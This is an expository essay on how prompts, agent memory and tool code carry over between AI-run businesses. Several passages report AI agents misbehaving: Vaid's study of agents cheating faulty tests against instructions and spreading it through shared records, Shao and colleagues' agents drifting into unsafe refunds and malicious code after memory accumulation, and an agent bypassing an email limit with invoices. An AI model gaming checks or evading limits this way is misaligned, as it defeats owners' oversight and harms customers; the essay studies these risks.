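People often run a template on a different model from the one its author used. Its instructions may not work there, even if the files arrive intact. In several relevant experiments, researchers took a prompt that people or programs had tuned for one model and gave it to another.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt tuning on chess puzzles, which are easy to score. Eight models started from a single sentence asking for the best move. Six automatic methods searched for better prompts on 559 puzzles, and another 559 were used for the final test. When a prompt tuned for one model was given to another, the second model's score rose in 31 of 49 cases, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 2. The prompt that most improved its own model's score lowered the scores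 of five other models. As in the second table of invented firms, the better prompt depended on the model.

Other tests are similarly mixed.

- In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 as well, but less than they helped DeepSeek-V3, and a few did worse than the untuned prompt.
- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) gave models each other's system prompts on 400 questions about whether one text follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percent on average, and the models gave the same answer as before on about 90 percent of the questions.
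- *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) tuned prompts for reading images on three models and moved them to a fourth. They scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher there than a rival method's prompt tuned on that fourth model. The best prompt of all, at 75.0 percent, came from tuning on the fourth model directly, and the imported ones fell 1.9 to 3.5 points short of it.

The disagreement makes sense if a prompt contains two kinds of text. Some of it is information that any model needs, such as a $40 refund limit or the steps of a laboratory procedure. The rest corrects one model's habits, such as an instruction to stop apologizing in every message, and is useless to a model without that habit. Li and colleagues' skills were mostly of the first kind and helped everywhere. An automatic search that optimizes one model's score will find plenty of the second kind.

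Shortening a prompt may also make it less portable. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports cutting prompts to the least text that still worked on one model, then testing them on others. Most of the shortened prompts still worked. One made with Qwen-2.5-32b worked on none of the other models, while a longer version from the same model worked on all of them, with an average accuracy of 93.4 percent. The longer version also came from a run with more randomness in the model's output, so length may not fully explain the difference. Still, the result suggests that an owner who trims a template to save money could remove lines that the current model doesn't need but the next one will. The Mail Boxes Etc. licensees who copied all 335 steps avoided a similar risk.

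### Where new versions come from

Developers edit instruction files often, so copies of a template are likely to change. Because a package is plain text, an owner can store every export and see which lines differ between any two. Paperclip also logs changes to each agent's settings and lets the owner restore an earlier version.

The library shows how companies can be copied with modification. Its 16 companies come from 14 outside projects. Three come from the same project, ClawTeam, and contain its single skill, but one is an investment firm with seven agents, another is an engineering team with five, and the third is a research laboratory with four. Paperclip's *company-creator*, a skill for turning a code project into a company, adds a footer with a link to the source, so a reader can trace the parent. Without such a record, a shared skill name can be mistaken for evidence of copying. GStack,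 the game studio and a code-review agency each have a skill called "design-review", but three authors may simply have chosen the same obvious name.

Agents can write new skills themselves, but on three combinations in SkillsBench, agents that did so before attempting a task passed 8.1 to 11.5 points less often than with no skills. Sometimes an agent never found the skills it had written, and sometimes the skills contained confidently stated errors. Because the agents wrote them before attempting the task, the result is weak evidence about notes that an agent makes after learning from a mistake, and stronger models have come out since. An owner who exports agent-written skills without testing them would still risk passing errors on to every later company.

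Selection among templates may have little to do with profit. The library lists the number of agents and skills in each company but not its revenue. A template with 167 agents may attract more copies than a profitable one with five, and in that case the covariance in Price's equation would favour large organization charts. An owner who clones only the profitable companies in a private portfolio would select for profitability, which is more useful.

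### Is a template a business model?

Someone who imports a company template may think of it as acquiring a business model. In *The business model as a generative replicator*, Brette and Chassagnon (2021) argue that a business model is a replicator, generative in Hodgson and Knudsen's sense, that the firm hosts. They also argue that it structures how the firm's members deal with outsiders in their industry.

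A template in use meets the generative condition, as any prompt in use does. Company B can also export its own package, so the copy can itself be copied. But a template depends less on its host than Brette and Chassagnon's business model does, since GStack's files would remain in the library even if every firm that used them closed.

A template fits less well in what it covers. GStack's files mostly describe how the agents work with one another, including who reports to whom, who reviews the code and who releases it, while Brette and Chassagnon are concerned with the firm's dealings with outsiders. An owner could write some of those dealings into the company file, such as who the customers are and what to charge, but anyone who imported the file would get only the text, not the relationships themselves.

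The first lamp shop refunds broken lamps under $40 without asking for a photograph because the manufacturer reimburses it. The owner exports the shop and imports it in another country, where a different manufacturer supplies the lamps and reimburses nothing. The second shop has the same refund rule, and it loses up to $40 on each refund. Copying the rule without the contract can be worse than copying neither, so the owner has to copy the contract too or change the rule.

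### A template without a model

One objection to treating text as the replicator is that a template does nothing without a capable model. Li and colleagues point out that a skill works only through a harness that loads it. Even then, a weak model gains little from it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's pass rate rose from 16.0 percent without skills to 20.1 percent with them, while GLM 5.1's rose from 32.7 to 58.4 percent in the same harness. One could conclude that the ability comes from the model's weights and the text only directs it to a task.

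The usual reply is that genes need a cell too, yet a genetic difference can still explain why some moths are dark and others pale. Similarly, if two software firms rent the same model and only one avoids weekend problems, the Friday rule can explain the difference, no matter how much of the work the model does.

A virus is a closer parallel than a moth. A moth gets its first cell from its mother along with her genes, whereas company B gets its model from an AI company that also supplies its competitors. A virus brings its own genes and relies on the machinery of whatever cell it enters. Viruses still evolve, but one that does well in one host may do badly in another. Company B's owner should therefore give it the 50 release requests before turning the schedules on, especially if it runs on a different model from company A.

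## Memory stores: Anthropic's AI-run shop after a change of model

A Paperclip export includes a company's instructions but not the notes its agents write as they work. How much this matters depends on how strongly the notes affect what agents do, and on whether a better model would make them unnecessary. Anthropic's San Francisco office has one of the best-documented shops run by an AI agent, and the shop kept trading while Anthropic replaced the model that ran it.

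### The shop before and after

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase of the shop, which Anthropic set up with Andon Labs, the company behind the vending machine simulation. For about a month in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The customers were Anthropic's staff, who called the agent Claudius and wrote to it on Slack. Its system prompt included an instruction to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

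Claudius could search the web, send emails, change prices and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit in the model's context window, the most text a model can process at once. Anything Claudius didn't write down would eventually drop out of its view.

The shop lost money. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research and sold them for less than they cost. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. An employee asked why it gave staff a 25 percent discount when 99 percent of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Perhaps it never recorded the decision,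 didn't check the record, or checked it and gave in to the next customer anyway. Anthropic doesn't establish which, but it lists learning and memory among the main difficulties of the first phase.

The notes could also contain events that never happened. On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with someone at Andon Labs who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then described a meeting, which never took place, where Anthropic's security staff told it that it had been modified as an April Fool's joke to believe it was human. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff and went back to normal. A later agent reading the notes could not have known this entry was false without asking somebody.

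Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) covers the months in which newer models ran the shop. Anthropic and Andon Labs changed much more than the model.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| **Instructions** | A short prompt about making a profit | A revised prompt, with a procedure for checking prices and delivery times |
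| **Records** | Notes, stock and prices | A customer database, and an inventory that always shows what each item cost |
| **Other tools** | Web search, email | A web browser, payment links, feedback forms, reminders |
| **Agents** | Claudius | Claudius, a chief executive agent and an agent that designs merchandise |
| **Sites** | San Francisco | San Francisco (two machines), New York, London |

The shop now rarely lost money in a week, and Claudius reliably found suppliers and set prices that left a margin. It was still easy to mislead. Claudius and the chief executive agent were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

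### Why the improvement has no single cause

Anthropic says the procedure was one of the changes that helped most. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its prompt made it check both with its research tools before answering. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but both were realistic. Anthropic compares procedures of this kind to institutional memory. In the terms used for the lamp shop, the lesson had moved from the memory store, where an agent might not look, to the system prompt, which the model receives every time.

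The chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, is harder to judge. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Seymour refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. On an item that costs $7 and sells for $10, a 25 percent discount cuts the profit from $3 to 50 cents, while a refund with no return causes a loss of $7. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

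The customers changed too. Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced discounts even if the software had stayed the same. Anthropic also kept adjusting the set-up and concedes that there was no clean break between the phases. With only one shop and one sequence of events, a fall in discounts could be due to the model, the prompt, the chief executive agent or the customers' boredom. Repeated runs of Andon Labs' simulation show that changing the model alone can change profits a great deal, so the newer models probably helped, but it is impossible to work out how much from the shop's accounts.

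Anthropic came closer to a comparison when it let Wall Street Journal reporters test the first-phase and second-phase set-ups in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters' machine went bankrupt after they talked the agent into giving away all its stock. But the two set-ups differed in several parts at once, so the trial did not test the effect of changing only the model.

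Anthropic also doesn't disclose what happened to the old notes. Sonnet 4.0 may have received everything Sonnet 3.7 wrote, including the imaginary meeting, or it may have started with an empty store. If the notes stayed and a habit from the old shop reappeared under the new model, memory would be a strong candidate for what carried it. Without knowing whether the notes stayed, we can't attribute any continuity between the phases to memory.

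### From one shop to the next

A note that guides the San Francisco shop for a year is a lasting record, but memory is a replicator only if someone copies such notes into another organization.

The New York and London shops might each have started with an empty memory store, or with a copy of San Francisco's that then drifted from the original. Or all the sites might have shared one store, so that a note written about a customer in San Francisco was available in London the same day. In that case, London would be a branch of the same organization, and nothing would have been copied. Anthropic doesn't say which arrangement it used, and its profit chart combines all the sites, so we can't tell whether the later shops avoided the first one's mistakes.

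Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that it runs whole shops and cafés in which a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes one of them, Andon Market, where an agent named Luna does the hiring, pricing and buying. According to Slashdot, Luna's starting fund had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000 by September 2026. That month Andon Labs began to offer other owners Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses. Pion can spread Andon Labs' software from one company to another, but Slashdot mentions no transfer of Claudius's records to Luna or to Pion's users.

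Copying a store of notes into a new shop would be inheritance of acquired characteristics. Nelson and Winter called their theory Lamarckian because it includes this kind of inheritance. Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, contrasts agents with a blacksmith, whose strong arms do not make his children stronger. Menon argues that an agent can write down a customer's preference or a mistake to avoid, and a new agent set up from the same configuration then has that knowledge from the start. He expects the knowledge of such lineages to compound over generations.

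Menon argues for this without testing it, and his claim depends on what "the same configuration" includes. His own software keeps an agent's character and values in one file and a log of its interactions in another. Somebody who copies only the character file gets an agent with the same character and values but no record of past customers. Most owners who import a company template are in a similar position.

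An owner who edits a prompt can also pass on something that the firm acquired, as the owner of the software company did with the rule against Friday releases. But the owner chose that sentence, whereas agents write notes as a by-product of work, perhaps dozens a day, with nobody checking them. Mistakes can therefore build up. Suppose the agents in each shop write 10 mistaken notes before the owner copies the store into the next shop, and a fraction $h$ of all the mistaken notes gets through. The number that a new shop inherits settles at

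$$x=h(x+10),\quad\text{that is,}\quad x=\frac{10h}{1-h}$$

The same formula earlier gave the lead of a population of firms over ordinary practice. If the owner catches half of the mistakes at each copying, a new shop inherits 10 mistakes. If the owner catches one in a hundred, it eventually inherits 990. Exact copying preserves useful notes as well as mistakes, so Menon's compounding wisdom requires a person or program to tell them apart.

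### Notes that never reach their readers

A copied note has no effect unless an agent sees it when making a relevant decision. A later version of Menon's software fetches only the five most relevant entries for an ordinary question, so an agent in a shop with 5,000 notes would see one in a thousand of them for any one decision. If the search misses the note about photographs, the agent won't know the refund policy, even though the shop inherited the file.

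Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, give examples of such failures from a system built at Huawei. A main agent directs a series of workers that each write one candidate program for a task, such as planning a cleaning route or speeding up code for graphics chips. The system gets up to 100 attempts per task. Between batches, the main agent studies the results and may revise its own methods, including the code that runs the search. On all 21 tasks, the main agent built up a memory that let later workers learn from those that had already finished.

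On the cleaning-route task, the main agent made a digest from the first line of each worker's report. Every report opened with the same standard sentence about verification, so the digest grew longer without containing anything useful. The main agent discovered this by reading the digest and switched to the line that described what each worker had changed. Until then, changing a worker's findings would not have changed the digest, so the findings could not influence later workers through it.

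Two other tasks had similar faults. In a mathematical task, the main agent meant to pass on the report about an earlier program but passed on the program's identification number. In a task about dividing up territory, workers labelled their ideas in a form that the program could not read, so a rule meant to favour new ideas had no labels to use. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the scores alone could not have exposed faults like these. An owner who copies a memory store to a second shop should therefore check what the agents there receive, as well as whether the files match.

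The content of the notes also matters. One task was to fit 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The main agent had been storing the programs that found good arrangements, but these depended on elapsed running time and did not reliably produce the same arrangement twice. After 17 attempts without progress, it stored the best arrangement itself, as a list of positions and radii, and gave that to every new worker. The sum then rose from 2.6287 to 2.6353. For a lamp shop, the equivalent would be to keep the supplier's agreed price on file as well as the account of how an agent negotiated it.

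Ahmed and colleagues did not run the system without its memory, so nobody knows how much of its success came from memory. All the workers also belonged to a single run on a single problem. Organon is good evidence that memory can pass between successive agents inside one organization, but Ahmed and colleagues describe carrying abilities from one task to the next as future work.

### Habits learned from good ratings

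Notes can change an agent's conduct even if nobody puts anything harmful into them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, using models whose weights stayed the same. They had a coding agent work through a collection of real software bugs three times and summarize the strategies that helped. They asked the agent to write malicious programs before and after adding these summaries to its input. Without the summaries, it refused 99.4 percent of the requests and successfully carried out 0.6 percent. With them, it refused 54.4 percent, successfully carried out 20.6 percent, and neither refused nor succeeded in the rest.

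In another experiment, which resembles the lamp shop, Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and checked its answers to ten test requests after every tenth round. The answers stayed about as safe as before until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had refunded a customer who had no good reason to ask, and the customer had given it a high rating. From then on, the agent treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This is a single simulation, so it doesn't establish how often such a change occurs, but it shows how one customer's high rating can change the way an agent handles refunds without any manager changing the policy.

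To compare models, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each listed past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request for which the best-rated action was wrong. In one, a medical agent whose past patients had liked reassurance told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The seven models, all leading ones in 2025, took an unsafe action in 71.8 percent of cases on average, but never did so without the histories.

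Shao and colleagues designed the histories to mislead, so the 71.8 percent figure does not estimate how often a real shop's notes would mislead it. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a later benchmark, mixes correct and misleading entries in the same memory, which is probably closer to what a shop would have. The 40 cases are still a close match for inheritance because the models followed records they had not produced, and agents in a newly copied shop would also start with records they had not produced.

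Telling the agents to treat memories as references rather than rules helped somewhat. The average rate of unsafe actions on the 40 cases fell from 71.8 to 51.4 percent, and the coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent. An owner can put that instruction in the prompt of every new shop, but judging by these figures, the notes would still strongly influence the agents.

### Cheating through a shared record

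Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how one agent's recorded work changes the behavior of other agents with the same weights. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written to fit the test and told agents to stop and report if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

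Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file listing each teammate's last submission and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The file is a small memory store because it records agents' work and later agents read it.

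Cheating fell only from 96 to 68 percent when Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet after seeing them, 59 of 172 agents cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came before any acceptance. Among warned agents, 20 percent cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82 percent when it had already been accepted. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

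Seymour Cash approved lenient treatment about eight times for each refusal. If Anthropic had copied these decisions into the London shop's notes, the agent there might have taken leniency to be the company's policy.

Vaid also tested whether the habit follows an agent to a new problem. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat on one problem moved to another, in the same conversation and with an empty team file, and 70 percent of them cheated again. Among agents whose first file had been empty, 32 percent cheated. In a second version, a fresh agent took over the new problem with nothing but the notes that its predecessor had written. Then the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Each group had 168 agents, so the standard error of that seven-point gap is about

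$$\sqrt{\frac{0.39\times0.61}{168}+\frac{0.32\times0.68}{168}}\approx 0.05$$

or five points, and the gap could easily be chance. Most of the habit stayed behind with the old conversation. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating passed from neighbour to neighbour, it vanished altogether on the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

A copied record had a much stronger effect when the problem stayed the same. In several experiments, Vaid took code from a real cheater in an earlier team and planted it in the file of agents who had never worked with that team. In one experiment, 81 of 84 agents cheated. This is close to a substitution test, because a record from one team changed the behaviour of another that had the same model and instructions. Unlike the handover notes, the planted record contained working code and concerned the problem the agents were trying to solve. Nobody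 has tried handing over the full team file along with a new problem, so we can't tell which difference mattered more. An online shop gets much the same refund request every day, so it is more like the case in which the habit spread.

The effect also depends on the model. Vaid gave three OpenAI models a team file containing either zero or one accepted cheat and measured the percentage of agents that cheated.

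| | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 44 | 96 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 9 | 86 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 17 | 58 |

If we treat each cell as a separate firm, as with the skills experiment, the record explains 77 percent of the variance, the model explains 18 percent, and their combination explains the remaining 5. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, with or without an accepted cheat in view. Adding it to the table with zero in both columns lowers the record's share to 35 percent and raises the model's to 50 and the combination's to 15. As with the invented firms, the shares depend on the mix of firms in the population.

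Switching to Claude may not make a tainted store of notes harmless. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

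## Tool code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The owner of the lamp shop can't be sure a copied note will reach the agent that needs it. Tool code controls refunds more reliably, because a refund function can block a payment whatever the agent has read. People usually write such code, but AI agents can also rewrite the programs they run on. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let agents do this over many generations and recorded which version came from which.

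The name refers to a theoretical machine proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite helps. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version instead.

### One cycle

The first agent consisted of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its weights fixed, and a small program that gave the model two tools, one to run commands and one to view or overwrite whole files. The agent's task was to fix real bugs in open-source Python projects from the SWE-bench benchmark. Its program also contained its prompts, so "code" here includes some text that the lamp shop would keep in a system prompt.

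Each cycle starts with an archive of agents, which at first holds only the original. The system picks a parent at random, but not with equal chances. If an agent solves a share $a$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(a-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05, about the same as one that solves 20 percent and has no children. Good agents therefore have more offspring, but no agent's chance of being chosen as a parent falls to zero.

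OpenAI's o1 model then reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces the child. The child attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can't, the system discards it. Otherwise it joins the archive and attempts 50 more tasks, and the strongest agents attempt 200 in total. In a run of 80 cycles, 51 percent of the children could still edit code.

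This procedure records the tool code's ancestry. Every agent after the first has one known parent, and the archive stores the exact lines that changed. One change in the best agent's ancestry made the program reject any solution that was empty or altered only test files and try again, making up to three attempts. Another let the agent view selected lines of a file, and a third let it replace a single passage instead of overwriting the file. The last two changes affected the same file. Its digital fingerprint after the line-viewing change is identical to its fingerprint before the passage-replacing change, so the descendant inherited the line-viewing tool exactly and built on it.

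The Darwin Gödel Machine stores the inherited code itself, so a researcher can find the edit that introduced a behaviour and see which agents descend from it. The family trees on Hugging Face contain only what publishers chose to write about their models.

### The gains, and what happens without the archive

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 percent. Of the human-designed open-source agents whose results the SWE-bench team had checked, the best solved 51 percent of the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks the system used for selection.

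On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, about two-thirds of the gain measured on the 50-task sample. Picking the best of many agents on 50 tasks favours agents that were lucky on those tasks. For the same reason, a firm that picks its best shop on one month's sales should expect that shop to do less well afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts of the method removed.

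| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Full system** | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| **Always picks the best agent as parent** | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| **The original agent writes every change** | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| **No archive; only the newest working agent has a child** | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The system made almost no progress without the archive. In a single line of descent, every later agent inherits a harmful edit, but the archive lets the system return to an older branch. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so always picking the top scorer would have excluded them. When the original agent wrote every change, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the improvement didn't require agents that had become better at editing themselves. Each system in these SWE-bench comparisons was run only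 once, and the full system's run cost about $22,000. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, with a mean of 40.7 percent and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

### The same code with different weights

Zhang and colleagues then kept the evolved code fixed and replaced the model. This is the first half of a substitution test with the roles reversed, since it measures how much of the code's effect depends on the weights it evolved with. The last column compares each gain with the gain on the original model.

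| Tasks and model | Original code (%) | Evolved code (%) | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original model)** | 20.0 | 50.0 | – |
| **SWE-bench: o3-mini** | 23.0 | 33.0 | 33% |
| **SWE-bench: Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 19.0 | 59.5 | 135% |
| **Polyglot: o3-mini (original model)** | 14.2 | 30.7 | – |
| **Polyglot: Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 32.0 | 33.3 | 8% |
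| **Polyglot: Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 35.6 | 36.8 | 7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from both sets of tests that the improvements carry over to other models. The SWE-bench results support this, though unevenly. On Polyglot, each Claude model solved about three more tasks out of 225 with the evolved code, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

The method used for the skills experiment gives opposite results on the two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, the code explains about three-quarters of the variance, the model 9 percent, and the interaction between them 17 percent. On Polyglot, the code explains 18 percent and the model explains 60 percent.

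The Claude models started out on Polyglot slightly above the level that o3-mini reached only with evolved code. Like a prompt tuned to one model's habits, the evolved code may mainly have corrected mistakes that o3-mini made and the Claude models did not. That explanation fits a larger experiment in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which evolved agent software separately for 24 combinations of eight programming languages and three models. Most of the gains came from preventing slips, such as submitting code that didn't compile or editing a test file by mistake. GPT-5-mini made few such slips and gained little in any language.

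Changing the tasks also gave a lopsided result. Code evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, nearly as high as code evolved on Polyglot itself. Code evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, a gain only 15 percent as large as the SWE-bench run's.

### A newer system and its critics

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolved an agent's software on 89 command-line tasks. The system keeps one line of versions and reverts edits whose predicted benefits don't appear. Ten rounds raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 69.7 to 77.0 percent. The same software then raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's pass rate by 10.1 points, Qwen 3.6 Plus's by 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 5.1, or between 70 and 138 percent of the original gain. GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 points at higher or lower reasoning effort, probably because the software's time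 limits suited the setting on which it evolved.

Lin and colleagues also put each evolved part into the original software by itself, which separates the code from the text around it.

| Evolved part added | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| **None** | 69.7 |
| **Memory (12 written lessons)** | 75.3 |
| **Tools** | 73.0 |
| **Middleware (code that runs between the model's steps)** | 71.9 |
| **System prompt** | 67.4 |
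| **All four** | 77.0 |

Each kind of code helped on its own, but the evolved prompt alone was harmful, perhaps because it told the agent to do things that only the other parts made possible. An owner who copied just the prompt into a new organization would have made it worse, although each of these differences amounts to only a few tasks.

Two other groups tested the same method and got weaker results. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, pointed out that Lin and colleagues had evolved and scored the software on the same 89 tasks. Wang and Zhu's group evolved it on 45 of the tasks, chose a version using 10 more, and scored it on the remaining 34. The average pass rate of three models was 63.2 percent both before and after. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEAGym*, found that each of three models did better on new tasks when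 running software evolved for it, but that the gains did not reliably transfer to the other models. Software evolved with DeepSeek's model raised GLM's score by 7.3 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. Software evolved with GPT-5.4 raised its own score by 5.5 points and lowered GLM's by 7.3. Each of these differences is only two to four of the 55 test tasks, so they are weak evidence of harm, but they do cast doubt on the uniformly positive results.

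The most direct successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), did better. It lets an agent learn from the attempts of agents on other branches of the tree. Code evolved with a small Qwen model raised that model's score on 60 SWE-bench tasks by 10 points. The same code raised the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model, from 45 to 75 percent. The larger model had scored lower than the small one with the original code, which was probably holding it back.

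These experiments suggest that evolved code transfers when the new model has the problem that the code solves. Weights can also come to depend on code. In *CoTrace* (2026), a model solved 35.0 percent of a set of software bugs when it ran on the program that had evolved along with it, and 24.7 percent when it ran on someone else's program.

For a single business, poor transfer to new tasks may not matter much. Wang and colleagues found large gains when the software adapted to one long computer game at a time. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score across 25 games rose from 43.3 to 77.5. Running a lamp shop is also one long task, and code that suits only lamp shops is worth copying into a second lamp shop.

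### People's part in the evolution

Tool code in the Darwin Gödel Machine passes the substitution test, since edits to it change how well agents work and their descendants inherit the edits. But Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmark, the selection formula and the condition for joining the archive, and the agents could not alter any of them. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a later system that also lets agents rewrite the procedure that produces changes, but keeps the archive and the same general plan of evolution.

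Models proposed every change, so the variation was far from random. The o1 model could see the hidden tests that the parent agent had failed. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and found no hard-coded answers. A firm that let an AI see the auditor's checklist before rewriting its accounting software would need to check for hard-coded answers too.

Editing one's own program is a coding task, so an agent that improves at the benchmark should also improve at producing children. Most firms lack this advantage, since selling more lamps doesn't make a shop better at rewriting its checkout software. The agents also had no customers, suppliers or debts, and they didn't pay for the models they used.

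### Code that fixes a routine in a firm

The Darwin Gödel Machine's check that rejects solutions touching only test files is its closest counterpart to the lamp shop's refund function. The check works the same way whichever model writes the solution, but the better editing tools help only if the model uses them well. A firm's software contains both kinds of code, and changing the model affects them differently.

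A pricing function that rejected any price below cost would have kept Anthropic's shop from selling metal cubes at a loss, no matter which model ran the shop. Checkout software can refuse orders from countries where the shop doesn't deliver, however persuasive the customer is.

Approval software controls less of the routine. It can require a chief executive agent to confirm every refund above $40, but that agent's answer still depends partly on its weights, and Seymour Cash approved far more requests than it refused. Even the lamp shop's refund function can stop an agent from paying $90 without a photograph, but it can't make a suspicious agent pay a $25 claim. To control both payments and refusals, the owner would have to connect the shop's complaint form directly to the function, so that no model makes the decision.

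Agents can also bypass the code, as Qwen did when it used Stripe invoices to get past its email limit. If the lamp shop's agent can issue store credit as well as refunds, it may respond to a limit on refunds by issuing more credit. So the owner should run the 50 refund requests with two different models and compare the total customers receive. If the totals match, the routine is in the code, and the second shop will have it once somebody copies the code.

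Evolving such code the way Zhang and colleagues did would be much harder for a shop than for a coding agent. Suppose 2 percent of visitors buy a lamp, and a new version of the checkout raises this to 2.2 percent. By the usual rule of thumb, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of visitors needed for each version is about

$$\frac{16\times0.02\times0.98}{0.002^2}\approx 78{,}000$$

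Eighty versions would need more than six million visitors. The owner could instead replay old orders to check whether a new version calculates tax correctly. But that wouldn't show how customers respond to a new price, because the customers in those records saw the old one.

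## Contracts and capital: three existing businesses bought for an AI manager

The lamp shop's owner can copy the checkout code into a second shop in an afternoon, but the second shop still needs its own customers, suppliers and money. It's hard to test how much these matter, because nobody can replace a firm's customers and leave everything else the same. A buyer can more easily keep a working business's customers and contracts and replace its manager. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco company, did this with three businesses in 2026.

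### An old business under a new manager

Sam Pasupalak and Kaheer Suleman, who sold the deep learning lab Maluuba to Microsoft in 2017, started Skyfall with Pasupalak's brother Sumit. In July 2026 they planned to buy one small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and double its revenue in six months. By November they had bought three small digital businesses, whose names they keep private. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that a network of AI agents called Steve-001 now runs all three.

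According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), the plan in July was for the AI to control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while people would only sign the acquisition documents, set up banking and file taxes. People have a larger role in the system that Skyfall AI announced in November, in which a human owner sets the goals and permissions and makes the most important decisions.

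Before Steve acts, the policy engine checks the proposed action against an ordered list of rules. Some rules come from the owner, and the system has learned others. The engine considers the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, holds it for approval, or blocks it. In Skyfall's example, Steve can refund up to $30 by itself and needs the owner's approval for anything larger. The lamp shop's refund function works the same way, except that it requires a photograph instead of the owner's approval. Steve can also rewrite its own code, skills and tests, but only within the owner's rules.

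Skyfall has not described the contracts that came with the businesses. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) reported that Skyfall was looking for a business that its owner ran alone or with one to five workers, who would receive a departure package. If the three businesses fit that description, the former staff took their habits with them, but the customers and their agreed terms could remain. For example, a subscriber who pays $20 a month keeps paying it until they cancel or somebody changes the price, even if everyone who set up the billing has left.

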